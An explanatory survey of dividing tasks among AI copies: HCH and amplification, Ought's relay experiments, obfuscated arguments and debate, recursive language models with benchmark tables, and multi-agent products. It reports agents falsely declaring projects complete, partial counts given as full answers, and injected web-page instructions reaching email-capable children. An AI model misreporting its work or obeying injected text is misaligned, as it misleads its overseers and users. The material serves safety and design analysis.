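k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

so a question that turns up once in about a thousand draws has a complexity of ten bits. Half the time, the person thinks of some larger question and picks one of its N subquestions. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. The more larger questions a subquestion fits, the likelier it is to turn up, and so the simpler it is. If N is 16, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent question only when it fits more than 32 larger questions that are equally likely. It has to discard about five bits of information about where it came from.

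A copy is safer when it can't guess the larger task, but withholding that context can also make its answers worse. Anthropic found that vaguely briefed copies duplicate work and leave gaps. In the tram example, A1 would have been more likely to mention the replacement buses if it had known that its answer was for a thirty-year comparison.

### What the security argument assumes

The dividing procedure is the best supported part, because Christiano wrote a program that carries it out. He does not think his measure of complexity is the right one. He also has not shown that every complex question divides into strictly simpler ones, and some appear not to.

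People could test whether the simplest questions are safe. Christiano estimates that one person working full time and generating a question every thirty seconds would produce about 200,000 a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe assuming it of 10³⁰. Those numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, and he doesn't know where between them attacks begin. These are guesses about people. If a language model will obey a one-sentence injected instruction, the simplest attack on it may fit inside a single piece, and then dividing the input won't protect it.

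The argument also assumes that a group of cooperative copies is cooperative as a whole, which Christiano treats as an open problem. One copy might answer "What does the user want?" and another "What would best achieve that?" Neither has done anything wrong, but together they pursue a written description of the user's wishes and may work against a user who has changed their mind. Christiano thinks the person in charge would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this problem and avoid them.

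Finally, copies limited to simple questions must still be able to solve hard problems together, a property Christiano calls universality. He has no proof that they can, but if they can, a giant table of human answers to simple questions, used often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve complex problems by breaking them into small, self-contained subtasks. Ought, a non-profit that worked on it, built Mosaic, a web application in which people answer questions in a tree and each person sees only one part. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) also describes Relay, a looser project meant to show how people divide problems when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers. Ben Goldhaber led Relay with help from Owain Evans. *Ought*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, dates their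 write-up to July 2020.

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone new to the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four.

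Four out of forty is weaker evidence against relays than it seems, because 48 hours allowed only 288 turns, or about seven per problem, and the turns were spread very unevenly. Fifteen problems never got more than five players. Since most chains stopped before reaching an answer, Goldhaber and Evans couldn't tell how long the relay would have taken to finish, so they couldn't compare it with a solo time. They didn't run a matched group of solo players either. The relay players were also new to this way of working and might have improved with practice. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo work on such problems.

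After 41 players had worked on one problem, its program still contained a line that set the first digit of a number incorrectly, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the error. On another problem, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was off by only 10⁻⁸. One participant recalled ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. This player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber's lesson was to begin by deciding what each part should return to whoever asked for it.

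Each relay player inherits everything earlier players wrote, including their mistakes, whereas each copy in HCH gets a fresh question. The 41-player failure is therefore better evidence about long chains of handovers than about trees of separate questions such as HCH.

Ought then turned from producing answers to checking them. A January 2020 technical report, listed in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, covers arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some false claims because their arguments contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

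### The same idea with language models

A language model can play Hugh for very little money, and early trials gave mixed results. In 2019, Ought had models split questions from Complex Web Questions and reached 30% accuracy. In EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, couldn't solve some arithmetic problems whole but solved them in small steps. The rules for splitting arithmetic problems are already known, so this is another result about following a given split rather than finding one. Recursive language models, which call themselves on parts of a long input, leave more of the splitting to the model.

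More recent theoretical work is about debate, a related method in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. This work is relevant to HCH because both methods rely on breaking a claim into smaller ones. It also addresses the objection about hidden errors, which is discussed below.

### Questions that do not divide

Translation is the standard counterexample. A French speaker translates a sentence using a feel for the language that they can't spell out as steps. If each copy sees only a phrase, the translation gets worse. If the copies divide the task finely enough, the group may no longer know French at all and may only be able to recommend a dictionary.

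Christiano accepts the loss. He proposes that the group learn to use outside knowledge, including human experts, instead of relying on what its members know. He and his colleagues also point out that consultation doesn't have to be efficient. M can still learn from Amp(M) if ten copies together do 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics.

This reply is good for problems where dividing the work helps a little, but less convincing for those where dividing hurts. People can divide some work very finely, as on assembly lines. But solving a large problem this way requires every necessary part to be divisible, and a single part that isn't can hold up the rest. One copy could do that part whole, but it would then see more than the security argument allows.

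### Knowledge that no small step reaches

A harder objection concerns what a tree of short-lived copies can understand. Suppose each person in a huge group knows arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops working after that day. The question is whether the group could invent an advanced training method for neural networks that depends on calculus. They could run any computer program by passing symbols around, because the question-and-answer tree can carry out any algorithm, but someone has to come up with the program. And if none of the copies understands the program they follow, their good intentions don't affect what it does, because they can't tell when to object.

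Christiano agrees that a system made of well-meaning parts isn't automatically well-meaning. He claims that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so he aims to start with weak agents that lack them and combine those agents without introducing any. He thinks that disagreement over whether people can do this and still reach difficult ideas is about how far thinking can be divided, and he would like to settle it by experiment. Ought regarded problems from halfway through a mathematics textbook as an especially hard case. A normal reader builds up the concepts over weeks, and the copies would have to write them all down in a form that a stranger could use in fifteen minutes.

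None of the experiments described here settles this. The 2018 tasks needed no new concepts, and the relay players were already competent programmers.

### Errors that no single copy can find

Suppose someone claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none between X and its square root. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so one of those two statements is false, but no known method can efficiently tell which. If a copy could tell, for any X, on which side of it the smallest factor lies, about 1,024 such answers would be enough to find the factor, which is believed to be infeasible. A copy that examines either statement will honestly report that it found no factor.

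Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The quick test reveals the error here, but other cases have no such test. People arguing for wrong answers to physics problems built long arguments in which even an expert opponent couldn't find the faulty step. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 50 steps at random finds the error 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the checker can't distinguish the argument from a sound one.

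According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the difficulty is that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to write out. A model can therefore explore only part of it, and whoever divides the problem can choose a division that hides the flaw. The same thing can happen in HCH without dishonesty if Hugh happens to divide a question into parts that no copy knows how to answer.

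Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one to pursue and is rewarded if the estimate proves wrong in the direction the prover predicted. For the two statements about factors, the estimator can answer 50% to each. Neither model knows which is false, so the prover can't gain by choosing one. Lying provably gains the prover almost nothing on average, even when the two models have similar computing power.

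The guarantee is weaker for true claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is stable, but a long proof in which every step has to hold may not be, and the tree could then reject a correct answer. The researchers did not settle how often real questions have stable arguments or how to train models with the protocol.

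### Errors that training carries forward

In iterated amplification, M learns from answers that are partly its own. Suppose each question depends on two subquestions, and imitation adds an error in 0.5% of cases at every level. The error rate then roughly doubles and gains half a point with each level, rising from 0.5% at the first to 1.5%, 3.5%, 7.5% and, at the fifth, 15.5%. Christiano and colleagues saw a much milder form of this tendency. M was always less accurate than the system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate on each level than M was on the level below.

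Several features of the design limited the losses. If subanswers contradicted each other or didn't lead to an answer, the dividing algorithm returned a question mark instead of a guess, a simple form of escalation. In the shortest-path task, the algorithm compared M's proposed next step with an alternative and kept the better one, which let it correct some of M's mistakes. The amplified system also used an average of M's recent versions, which seemed to make training steadier.

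Similar checks are possible with people and open-ended questions, but they catch fewer errors. Comparing answers from several copies misses any misreading they share, and in this scheme the wrong answer they agree on also becomes training data for the next version.

Training also removes the protection that dividing the work was supposed to give. In the tree, no copy sees the whole of a long hostile document. The trained M reads the entire context at once, and Christiano and colleagues stress that it may solve problems quite differently from the tree. It will resist a long attack only if it has learned to respond to such documents as the tree would, and its training examples may include few of them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore describes a version in which Amp(M) trains M and also inspects it whenever the system that M imitates changes. Christiano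 also relies on a stronger overseer to examine the weaker model's internal workings, and he counts this among the hard problems his approach still has to solve.

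## Recursive language models: a model that calls itself on parts of its input

In the 2018 amplification experiments, a hand-written algorithm divided each question. A recursive language model looks at its input and writes its own algorithm, as a short program that can send pieces of the input to copies of the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025; revised May 2026) proposes this for inputs that are longer than a model's context window, and for inputs that fit but that the model handles badly. The idea resembles HCH, except that a program collects the copies' answers.

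### The input as a variable

The harness stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session, instead of putting all of it in the model's context window as usual. The root receives only the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that searches or slices the variable. The code can also call a function, `ask` in the sketch below, which sends text to a child and returns the child's reply.

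```
session.input = the user's input
history = [length and opening of the input, instructions]
repeat
    code = root(history)
    printed = session.run(code)     # code may call ask(text) in a loop
    history = history + code + the start of printed
until the code has set session.answer
return session.answer
```

In most systems that delegate, the root model has to write out each child's task, and each report takes up room in the root's context window. In a recursive language model, the root can use three lines of code to start a thousand children on a thousand slices of the input and store their reports in variables. The root sees a report only if its code prints it, and the harness truncates long printouts. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, GPT-5's 272,000-token window has room for 136 turns, and each turn can start any number of children.

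The final answer can therefore depend on reports that the root never read. In one run, the root printed the size of its result (10,731 pairs of users) and the first five pairs, then returned the variable that held all of them.

Programming sessions that start other sessions slightly predate recursive language models. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a session that starts another for a subtask and gets a value back. Zhang and colleagues also put the user's input into the session, so a longer input doesn't take up more of the root model's context window.

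At depth 0, the root has the session but no children. At depth 1, its children are plain model calls that read text and return text. At depth 2 and above, children can have sessions and children of their own.

### One question, traced

One test question asked who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish. The input was 1,000 documents totaling about 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 was the root model, and its calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

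1. The root's code searched every document for words such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", and for "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew that the question doesn't name. It printed the text around each match.
2. A match in one document looked promising, so the code sent that passage to a child and stored the reply in a variable called `answer6`. The child named Maria Dalmacio.
3. The root sent the document to another child, which confirmed the year (2017), the thirteenth anniversary and the winner's full name, Maria Camille Dalmacio. One more call removed the middle name, and the root returned the correct answer.

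The run cost 7.9 cents, because the models read very little of the input. But it depended on GPT-5 guessing the name of the dish. The second child could have caught a misread name, but it saw only the article the root had picked, so it couldn't have reported a better match elsewhere.

### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with others on four tasks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a large program. BrowseComp-Plus, the source of the stew question, consists of research questions about a fixed set of documents. In OOLONG, the model receives thousands of short questions, must work out what kind of answer each one calls for (a number, a place, a person and so on), and then answers questions about the totals. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same material, but the model must list every pair of users whose questions meet some condition. The list is scored by F1, which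 is high only if it contains most of the right pairs and few wrong ones.

The table gives scores in per cent, with the average cost per question where they measured it.

| Arrangement | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
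| Summarising agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

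On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 alone scores 0.1% against 58.0% for the recursive model at depth 1, although the input would fit into GPT-5's context window eight times over. The length of the answer is probably part of the difficulty. In one of these tasks, a root model found 131 users who met the condition, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. GPT-5 alone has to write out every pair, whereas a recursive model can generate them with a loop and return the variable that holds them.

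The summarising agent reads documents until its context window is full, replaces them with a summary and continues. It scored 70.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 91.3% for the recursive model at depth 1. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries and GPT-5 give the final answer. They found comparable results when GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, but they tested this on only 20 questions.

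The depth-1 runs on BrowseComp-Plus cost 99 cents, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 it would have cost to have GPT-5-mini read all the documents. However, costs vary a lot between runs. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median call to the plain model, but the average was higher because in a few runs the model had trouble and kept going.

### What the session does without any children

With the session but no recursive calls (the depth-0 row), the model scored 88.0% on BrowseComp-Plus. Allowing calls at depth 1 added 3.3 points, or five of the 150 questions. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored slightly higher than any recursive version once it had the documents in a file. So the objection that most of the performance comes from the session is right for finding a few facts in a large collection.

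On OOLONG, by contrast, the session without calls scores 36.0%, below plain GPT-5, and adding calls raises the score to 56.0%. A keyword search can't reliably tell whether the answer to a question is a place or a person, so a model has to read each line. On OOLONG-Pairs, the session accounts for most of the rise from 0.1%, and calls add another 14 points at depth 1 and 32 at depth 3, although this task has only 20 questions.

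Zhang and colleagues give much the same account. They consider the session necessary for long inputs and the calls useful where nearly every line matters. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, as both root and child, the CodeQA score was highest without any calls, at 66.0%, and fell to 44.0% at depth 3.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that recursion at depth 1 helped on complex tasks but did worse than the plain model on simple retrieval. Deeper recursion led to redundant calls, broken output formats and very long waits. GPT-5's gain from greater depth on OOLONG-Pairs may therefore not carry over to other models.

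### Why small windows are enough in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies recursion for long reasoning rather than long inputs. Its model can call itself on a subtask and gets back only the answer. The paper proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each instance needs exponentially less context than a single instance that writes out the whole computation.

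More exactly, for any S at least as large as the length of the input, instances with windows proportional to S can together solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in 2^O(S) steps, which is exponential in S. A Turing machine is a standard idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up in a fixed table of rules what to write, where to move and which state comes next.

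The proof follows such a machine without recording every step, which would take about a trillion entries for a trillion steps. Instead, to find what a cell contains after step t, an instance first queries a child for the head's position after step t − 1.

- If the head was somewhere else, step t didn't touch the cell, so the instance asks what the cell contained after step t − 1.
- If the head was on the cell, the instance asks for the machine's state and the symbol there, looks up the rule and returns the symbol the machine wrote.

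The children do the same until the questions reach step 0, where the input gives the answer.

Suppose the tape reads 0 1 1, and the machine starts on the left, flips each symbol and moves right. After three steps, the middle cell contains 0, which we can check by working backward. The third step changed only the last cell, so the middle cell still contains what the second step wrote there. That step flipped it from 1 to 0.

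Each instance needs only the input, a step number, a position and a few short replies. The exponential saving comes from writing the step number in binary, where a number up to a trillion takes about 40 digits.

The drawbacks are depth and time. The chain of child instances can be as long as the computation itself. Because instances repeat the same calls, the bound on the number of calls grows as 4^T for T steps, or roughly 10⁶⁰ for a hundred steps. Storing every answer for reuse would remove most of this repetition, but the basic model doesn't do this.

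The theorem assumes that every instance can read the whole input, so it doesn't justify cutting a long input into pieces, as Zhang and colleagues' system does. Yang and colleagues also prove that recursion with any fixed depth limit can compute no more than a single instance that keeps summarising its own work, and they include Zhang and colleagues' method in this category. This is compatible with recursion scoring 91.3% on BrowseComp-Plus against 70.5% for summarising, because the proof is about what error-free instances could compute, while real summaries lose details. The depth-limit proof may not apply to Zhang and colleagues' system, since it assumes each instance has a bounded workspace and a Python session can store variables of any length.

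### A decomposition that nobody has found

A proof that a decomposition exists doesn't give a model a way to find it. Yang and colleagues' construction starts from a machine that already solves the problem and builds that machine's rules into the model's weights. Nobody has such rules for a question like whether a lease is fair to the tenant. HCH has the same difficulty.

Yang and colleagues specified how to split the problem in their experiments. They trained a small model to determine whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions. The model learned a standard search procedure, in which an instance fixes one choice, calls a child instance to check whether the rest can work, and tries the opposite choice if the child returns "No". It solved 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones, and 64% of puzzles with more conditions than any in training, where guessing gets 50%.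 Larger models such as GPT-4o scored 46–53% on this last group, but they had not been trained on the procedure.

They also trained a tiny model from scratch to reproduce a solver's search through positions in 4 × 4 Go. No instance of the model needed more than 54 tokens of context, while a model that wrote out the whole search needed up to 16,356. Both were then tested on searches longer than those in training, with the correct earlier steps supplied at each step. The recursive model got every step right in 38.5% of these searches, and the model that wrote everything out did so in 1.0%. The searches used 316 instances on average. If errors are independent, a 38.5% success rate means that each instance is right about 99.7% of the time, so most long searches contain an error even when each copy is very reliable.

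Zhang and colleagues used LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another, to test how well a model divides problems for itself. GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% of the mathematics problems alone but only 5.6% as a recursive model. On chess problems, recursion raised its score from 36.6% to 93.0%. When they added detailed instructions to split each problem into parts, give every part to a child and check each answer before using it, the recursive model's mathematics score rose to 32.0% and its overall score rose from 50.6% to 65.6%.

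So on mathematics, the model could use a good way of dividing up a problem but seldom came up with one unprompted. Recursion may not explain the improvement, because plain GPT-5.2 scored 37.0% on mathematics with similar instructions. On the test as a whole, the instructions lowered plain GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 28.6%.

### Children that are full agents

At depth 1, a recursive language model's child can only read the text it receives. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives each child the same tools as its parent, so it can read and write files, run commands, search the web and start children of its own. The root writes a script with one task for each entry or group of entries in a document. The children run in parallel and write their results to a shared file, and the script combines them. Anthropic offers a similar feature in Claude Code.

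By default, the harness allows three levels of child agents, but it doesn't limit how many a script can start. If the root and each agent on the first two levels started a thousand children, the third level would have a billion. Lumer and colleagues use scripts partly because a script can get around model providers' limits on how many tool calls a model can make in one turn.

The system scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, using GPT-5 throughout. For comparison, Cao and colleagues had earlier reported 71.8% for a single coding agent and 64.4% for a recursive language model, both with GPT-5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored 89.8%.

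Lumer and colleagues credit the gain to the harness, since the model is the same. That is fair for the harness as a whole, but they didn't test its parts separately, so the gain could come from the tools, the number of children or the instructions. They also give no measured costs. The advantage is mostly on shorter inputs. GPT-5 scored at least 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but above that it beat the coding agent's overall average at only two of six lengths. Lumer and colleagues write that it also beats the average at 4 million tokens, but it scored 66.7% there. Each length has only 14 to 16 questions, so these figures are rough.

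Scores were low on questions that ask for a number, at 69.3%. The benchmark gives 0.75 of a point for a count that is off by one and 0.56 for a count off by two. If the children misread one entry in a thousand, a document with 1,772 entries ends up with about two wrong labels. The script adds up the labels correctly, but any wrong label that affects the count carries over into the total.

### How runs go wrong

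A run ends when the root marks something as its final answer, and models often mark the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues saw models submit a plan as the answer. In the Qwen3-Coder runs they collected for training, the model misused the marker for an answer written directly in 16% of turns and the marker for an answer stored in a variable in 13%.

In one OOLONG-Pairs run, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder used child calls to label the questions and built the full list of pairs in a variable, but failed to submit it. It then repeated the work five times with new calls. When the harness required an answer, the model wrote out a wrong list instead of returning the stored one.

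A partial count can also be mistaken for a complete one. In one OOLONG run, the model was told to compare two totals over 3,182 questions without estimating. The counting code that Zhang and colleagues show covers only the first 1,000. The answer happened to be right, but the required format left no room to say that the count omitted more than 2,000 questions.

Qwen3-Coder also makes far too many calls. The function it wrote for that OOLONG run made a separate call for each line, which would mean thousands of calls for one question. GPT-5 typically makes about ten. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions, telling it to put around 200,000 characters into each call. They acknowledge that the cost of calls can rise sharply and leave safeguards to later work.

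These calls take a long time because Zhang and colleagues' program runs them one at a time. In the OOLONG-Pairs run, labelling 794 lines in batches of 100 took eight calls and 77 seconds. At that rate, a thousand calls would take more than two and a half hours. Lumer and colleagues run children in parallel, so the root waits only for the slowest, but a mistaken loop can then run up costs much faster.

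Finally, the root has to write code competently. Qwen3-Coder's code contained many more syntax errors than GPT-5's, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse average results at greater depth to these errors, since every child with a session can make them too. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, performed poorly as a root until they trained it on about 1,000 of Qwen3-Coder's successful runs, in which they had corrected the misused markers. Its scores then rose by a median of 28% on the four tasks, and its runs became more than three times as fast. The training focused on the root's work because a child at depth 1 only has to answer an ordinary question.

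## Anthropic's Research, OpenAI's multi-agent interface and Cursor's coding swarm

In a recursive language model, a program collects the copies' answers, and the root may never read them. In most commercial systems, the parent collects the answers itself, so the results depend on how well it briefs its children and how much they report back. Research, a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, splits a question among several children that search the web and the user's files. OpenAI sells developers an interface that lets a model start and direct other instances of itself. Cursor, which makes programming software, has had hundreds of agents write large programs together.

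### A question to Research

Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants the names of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent searched for them slowly, one after another, and failed. Research found them by sharing out the work. In June 2025 it handled a question like this:

1. The lead agent, which is the root, works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window. Once the window passes 200,000 tokens, the harness cuts off part of the contents, and the plan has to survive that.
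2. The lead writes a task for each child and starts three to five children at once.
3. Each child searches, reads the results, considers what is missing and searches again. It can run three or more searches at the same time.
4. Each child returns condensed findings, in this case a list of names. The lead combines them and can start more children if there are gaps.
5. A citation agent goes through the report and the documents and finds the passage that supports each claim.

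Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the instruction behind the second step. It requires the lead to start its children, typically three, in parallel. Working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

The citation agent reads documents that the lead has seen only through the children's reports, so it may well catch an unsupported claim. But its job is to find sources for what the final report already contains, so if a child missed a board member, that name will still be missing.

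### Fifteen times the tokens of a chat

With Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as children, Research outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 57% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores or the questions, but it notes that multi-agent systems do especially well on questions that split into independent lines of search.

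According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so Research uses nearly four times as many as the kind of agent it beat. The number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on the BrowseComp search test. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

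Some of the 90.2% may therefore come from the larger token budget. A single agent with the same budget might close part of the gap, although it would have to drop some of what it had read each time its context window filled up. The choice of model also matters, since switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic recommends delegating to copies of a model only when the answer is worth the cost of the tokens. In 2025 it advised against delegating work whose parts depend heavily on one another, and gave most programming as an example.

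### What goes into a brief

Early versions of Anthropic's Research started fifty subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The agents also distracted one another with constant updates.

Many faults came from the briefs. The lead would write something like "research the semiconductor shortage" and leave the rest to the child. In one case, a child looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each interpreted its task reasonably, but none could see what the others were doing. Anthropic responded by teaching the lead to specify the objective, output format, tools and boundaries. Boundaries would have helped most in this case, because the lead could have assigned 2021 to one child and 2025 to another, and told each to leave the other period alone.

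Course slides from UT Austin give an example brief for a small bug. The child agent must find out why a PDF schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing anything. It may search two named folders but must not redesign the build system. It stops after finding one testable cause or after twelve minutes.

A brief like this makes the report much easier to check, because the parent can open the file at that line. But it also limits what the child can find. If the schedule is out of date for two reasons, a child that stops after finding one has followed its brief, but fixing that cause alone won't correct the schedule.

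Anthropic also included rules in the lead's instructions for how much effort to spend on a question. The lead should use one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four children making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten children for complex research. A model may not follow its instructions, so these rules reduce the risk that the lead will create fifty children for a simple question but don't eliminate it.

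Human testers noticed, as automated tests had not, that the agents preferred pages written to rank highly in search results over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. Guidance on judging sources helped. Poor tool descriptions caused other errors. To fix one of them, Anthropic had another agent try the faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

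### Files instead of retelling

Even a good report loses information when the lead agent retells it, which Anthropic compares to the game of telephone. To work a child agent's long analysis into an answer, the lead also has to read the whole text and rewrite much of it.

Its remedy is to let the child save the finished work to a file and send the lead only a short reference. The lead can pass the reference on, and whoever needs the work opens the original. This suits programs, charts and structured reports, which a retelling could easily damage, and it keeps them out of the lead's context window. The drawback is that the lead may deliver work it hasn't read, including any mistakes the child made.

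### What Anthropic has changed since

In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Research, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish. The lead agent couldn't redirect the subagents while they worked, the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

Anthropic's later product for developers, Claude Managed Agents, removes much of this waiting. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a lead that investigates a fault while its children go through error logs, support tickets and the history of recent changes. They work on shared files, and the lead can check back with a child partway through. According to *Multiagent orchestration*, the lead can also send follow-up questions to a child that has already reported, as in Claude Code.

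For larger jobs, the lead can write a program that runs many agents in the background and passes results from one to the next, much as the recursive agent harness of Lumer and colleagues does. The lead is then free to talk to the user, but it can't send follow-up messages to those agents. Anthropic suggests instructions for such a run that address omissions. In a contract review, for example, one agent reads each contract and a second checks all of them for what the first missed, including those where the first found nothing. If an agent fails, the final report has to list its contract as not covered. One can also tell the lead to present its plan and wait for approval, but Anthropic points out that nothing enforces this.

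Managed Agents sets stricter limits than a written rule about effort. Ordinary delegation goes only one level deep, a session can have at most 25 children at a time, and a developer can set a spending limit that pauses background runs when the session reaches it. JessYT reports in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* that a June 2026 release raised Claude Code's depth limit from one level to five.

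### OpenAI's six actions

OpenAI's interface, which is still in beta, gives every agent a mailbox as well as a path such as /root/reviewer/tester. Agents manage one another through six actions:

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Starts a child with a first task |
| `send_message` | Puts a message in an agent's mailbox without starting a turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives more work to any existing agent except the root, and starts or resumes its turn |
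| `wait_agent` | Waits until something arrives in the caller's own mailbox |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Shows the tree, each agent's status and its last task |

Suppose the root assigns the reviewer a program change to check, then finds that the change also affects payments. If the reviewer is still working, `send_message` is enough. If it has finished, a message sent this way stays in its mailbox until something starts a new turn, so the root should use `followup_task` instead. When the reviewer is done, the interface delivers its final answer to the root, labelled with the sender and message type. OpenAI doesn't restrict `followup_task` or `interrupt_agent` to the caller's own children, so the tester could apparently give the researcher work or interrupt it.

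The root agent can block the whole tree by waiting for a child. Some tools run in the developer's application, and over ordinary web requests the application supplies their results only after the current response ends. If the root waits for a child that is itself waiting for one of these results, the response can't end. One of OpenAI's sample programs therefore instructs the root to finish its turn instead of waiting.

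Another sample program guards against bad reports. Two children each look up one of two proposals, and the root looks up the first proposal itself before waiting for their findings. It then uses what it read to check the comparison. This takes one extra lookup and would expose a false report about the first proposal, but not about the second.

### Three active children, any number in total

OpenAI's multi-agent interface allows three active subagents by default. The limit applies to the whole tree, so grandchildren count towards it, but the root doesn't. Developers can raise the limit as high as they like.

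The default limits how fast a tree can grow but not how large it gets, because neither its depth nor the total number of children has a fixed limit. If each child takes two minutes and is immediately replaced, running three at a time adds up to ninety children an hour. The interface also doesn't support the setting that otherwise caps the number of tool calls in a request. Developers can add an instruction, such as not to start children unless the user asks for them, but they would have to enforce a hard limit on the total in their own application.

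Developers also can't read the tasks that parents write for their children or the messages between agents, because both arrive encrypted. They can see which agent started which, which agent wrote to which, and any text the agents produce as ordinary output. So if a child does the wrong thing, the developer may not be able to tell whether the parent briefed it badly or the child ignored a good brief. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, by contrast, a developer can read the events of each child's session.

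### The same tools for every agent

Agents in an OpenAI tree share their tools as well as their model. A tester that needs to search the code can do so, and the parent doesn't have to predict which tools each child will need.

However, although the children divide up the reading, each has every tool in the request, even a child that only has to read web pages. If one of those tools sends email, an injected instruction on a web page reaches an agent that can send email. In a tree with twenty children, any of the twenty could act on such an instruction.

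A developer can limit the damage for tools that run in their own application, because each request includes the name of the agent that made it. For example, the application could accept email requests only from the root. Rules that distinguish between children by name would be less reliable, because a parent chooses its children's names when it starts them. The root might also still send the email itself because of something in a child's report.

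In Managed Agents, a developer can define a child with its own model and tools, such as a researcher that is the only agent with access to the company's code on GitHub. But by default the lead can also define children while it works, and these get the lead's tools. Developers who want to keep the agents' access separate have to turn off the lead's ability to define children.

### Cursor's planners and workers

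Programming is a harder test of delegation than search, because every agent changes code that the others depend on. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor tried to build a web browser with agents and went through several failed designs.

Cursor found that a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent lost track of the job and kept announcing success far too early. It then let agents with equal roles coordinate through a shared file, where they could see each other's work and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file to change it, but agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. The agents also chose small, safe changes and left the difficult parts undone. A later design put one agent in charge of planning, starting workers, reviewing and merging their code, and deciding when the job was finished. That agent sometimes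 stopped for no reason, did the work itself or declared the project complete too early.

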